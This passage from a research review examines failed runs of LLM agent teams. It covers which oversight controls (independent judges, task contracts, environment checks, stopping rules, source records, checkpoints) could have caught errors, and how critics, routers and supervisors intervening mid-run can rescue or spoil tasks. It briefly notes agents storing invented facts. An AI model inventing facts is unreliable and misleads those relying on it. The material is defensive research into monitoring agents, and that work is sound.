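The team typically made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error. In a Who&When run described by Ma and colleagues, for example, the orchestrator told the file surfer to open a PDF that the web surfer had apparently never downloaded, and got the reply "File not found." The team made a new plan at step 31, which led to the same message. The agents were still trying to resolve it when the content filter ended the run at step 50. The human label marks step 4 as the mistake, but Ma and colleagues found no obvious error there.

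### What a restore or another control could have reached

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had reached state shared with other agents. These figures are for a restore alone, whereas AgentRewind's gains depended on adding a note about what had gone wrong. Such a note could also warn an agent about a faulty plan.

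They also judged which controls would have both detected the error and reached the affected state. A run could have several such controls but only one most direct control.

| Control | Could have reached | Most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent did not use | 70 runs (74%) | 11 runs |
| A task contract fixed at the start | 64 runs (67%) | 17 runs |
| A fresh check of the environment before acting on a belief | 41 runs (43%) | 17 runs |
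| A rule for stopping or asking for help when stuck | 38 runs (40%) | 14 runs |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 runs (38%) | 20 runs |
| A checkpoint and restore | 1 run (1%) | 0 |

The judge comes first because so many runs contained unused evidence, most of which a judge would miss if it read only the agent's own summary. A task contract records the required outcome, the limits of the task and the evidence needed to accept the result, and it stays the same when the plan changes. In ten runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or different task, and a contract would have let a verifier compare the team's work with the original question. In the PDF example, a fresh check would have looked for the file before telling an agent to open it. Recording sources was the most direct control in more runs than any other because it would block invented facts.

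The checkpoint scored low even though a restore could have saved 35 runs. This is probably because a checkpoint doesn't detect errors, so something else must first trigger the restore.

The table contains judgements about what might have worked, because nobody reran the tasks with these controls. It also counts only possible benefits. Every run in the study had failed, so the study could not show how often a judge or a stopping rule would interrupt a run that was going to succeed.

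The teams also ran on older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer models may use evidence better. The tasks were question answering and programming in isolated environments, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. For agents that send messages or make payments, a restore would probably suffice less often.

### Interventions that harm successful runs

Wang and colleagues warn that a single intervention can rescue some runs and disrupt others, citing an experiment in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). An agent running on Qwen3-14B did simulated household chores. At a chosen point, the researchers split each run in two. One copy continued as before, while the other first performed a refresh, an extra action in which the agent looks around again. In some runs, the researchers had already replaced the agent's current observation with one from two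 actions earlier.

| Observation | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 of 106 tasks | 6 of 106 tasks |
| Outdated | 17 of 106 tasks | 10 of 106 tasks |

With outdated observations, 27 outcomes changed, for a net gain of seven tasks. In a separate test, a refresh rescued ten tasks, and a version that hid the new observation from the agent rescued eight of the same ten, so new information was not the only reason for the rescues. The extra action may have been enough to change what the agent did next. Asking the agent to replan without looking again lowered success by 15 percentage points when its observation was accurate and had no clear benefit when the observation was outdated.

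Xiao and colleagues then trained a router, a small program that decides whether to refresh. It estimates the chance of success with and without a refresh, using only information available at that point in the run. Over 300 test runs, the router raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, turning 11 failures into successes and two successes into failures. It never intervened when the observation was accurate. A simpler detector that checked only for signs of a faulty observation intervened about as often and raised success by 2.0 points. The difference could be due to chance.

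Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a rule for when intervening helps. As with self-correction, it must fix more runs than it spoils. Let p be the share of runs that fail without an intervention, r the share of those failures that it rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it disrupts. Intervening raises the success rate only if

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot test with Qwen-3-8B on household chores, intervening rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and disrupted about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). At those rates, intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, so the predicted gain in success rate was about 4.5 percentage points (10.7 from rescues minus 6.2 from disruptions). At the same rates, intervening would lower the success rate of an agent that failed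 half its tasks by 22 points.

Acting on accurate predictions of failure can still make an agent less successful. Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic that scored 0.94 at distinguishing failing runs from successful ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect critic scores 1. When the critic predicted failure, the harness undid the agent's last action and let it try again. With MiniMax-M2.1, this lowered success on a set of multi-step questions from 64% to 38%. All the harm on those questions came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately.

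They recommend measuring p, r and d on 50 to 100 tasks before using an intervention more widely. Running a task twice and choosing the better result may work better than interrupting a run. On the same questions, always choosing the better of two finished runs would have gained 7 to 11 points, compared with 4 to 8 for intervening only in runs that were going to fail.

Choosing between kinds of intervention is also difficult. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a router that picked an intervention in advance based on the task reached 39.4%, while using the same method every time reached 45.3%.

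### Rerunning failed tasks with a repair in place

Ma and colleagues tested repairs by rerunning tasks from Who&When. They collected new failed runs because the published logs did not contain enough state to resume from. For each plan an agent team had tried, a model predicted the step where the plan went wrong and rewrote the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that step. The agents then continued from there.

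One task required finding a Chicago building through a clue in NASA's archive of daily astronomy pictures. In the original Who&When run, the team scrolled through the archive, got stuck in its calendar, returned to much the same approach, and was trying web address patterns when the content filter ended the run. In the new run, the web surfer was again scrolling aimlessly. The repair was an instruction to search the archive by keyword within the right week, and the team then found the Marquette Building and its architects, Holabird & Roche.

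On the Who&When tasks, 17.6% of the repaired attempts succeeded. Asking the model to criticize and revise its work at the end fixed none of 26 failed runs. However, the model that wrote the repairs had access to the correct answer, which a system repairing a live task would not have. Many attempts were inconclusive because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. The method solved three tasks that had been inconclusive after the researchers gave the web surfer a way to jump to the bottom of a page and improved its handling of PDFs, neither of which a rollback could have done.

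A rerun can also succeed by luck. On a set of maths problems, 49.0% of repaired attempts succeeded, but there was no comparison with unrepaired reruns. *MASIF* (2026) made that comparison with the same kind of maths team and problem set, and found that rerunning without repair rescued 42.1% of failed runs. Repair had no clear additional benefit in that setting, but it did in four of the seven settings tested. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports validated repairs for 42.7% of failed runs, but it accepts either an actual rerun or a predicted outcome as validation.

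In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used 62 failures from a simulated online shop, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A second model read the whole failed run and replaced one action. The original agent then continued from that point five times with the new action and five times with its own. To subtract the effect of luck, they measured repair as the difference between the two success rates.

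Among 13 recent models, Grok 4.7 raised success the most, by 51.3 percentage points, and the lowest-ranked model raised it by 32.3, although the differences between models were not statistically reliable. All 13 models were unable to repair the same five failures. Replacement actions that made the agent read something it had skipped raised success by 41.1 points. This supports Wang and colleagues' emphasis on unused evidence, although in most of their runs the evidence was already in an agent's context.

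In a second test, a supervisor watched each run without knowing how it would end and could replace one action just before an irreversible step, such as a refund. Of the four models that took both tests, three did about as well as they had after the fact, but GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement fell from 45.2 to 30.6 points. That model tended to intervene early by making the agent read something, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later.

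The supervisors also intervened in some of the 25 runs that were going to succeed, between one and eight times each, with almost no effect on the outcome. This is a much better result than Vasudev and colleagues got with their critic. One reason may be that Canale and Soulis selected successful runs that nearly always succeeded again when restarted, which made those runs hard to disrupt. Repairs after a failure relied on restoring the simulated shop exactly, including undoing any refunds already paid, which a real shop could not do.
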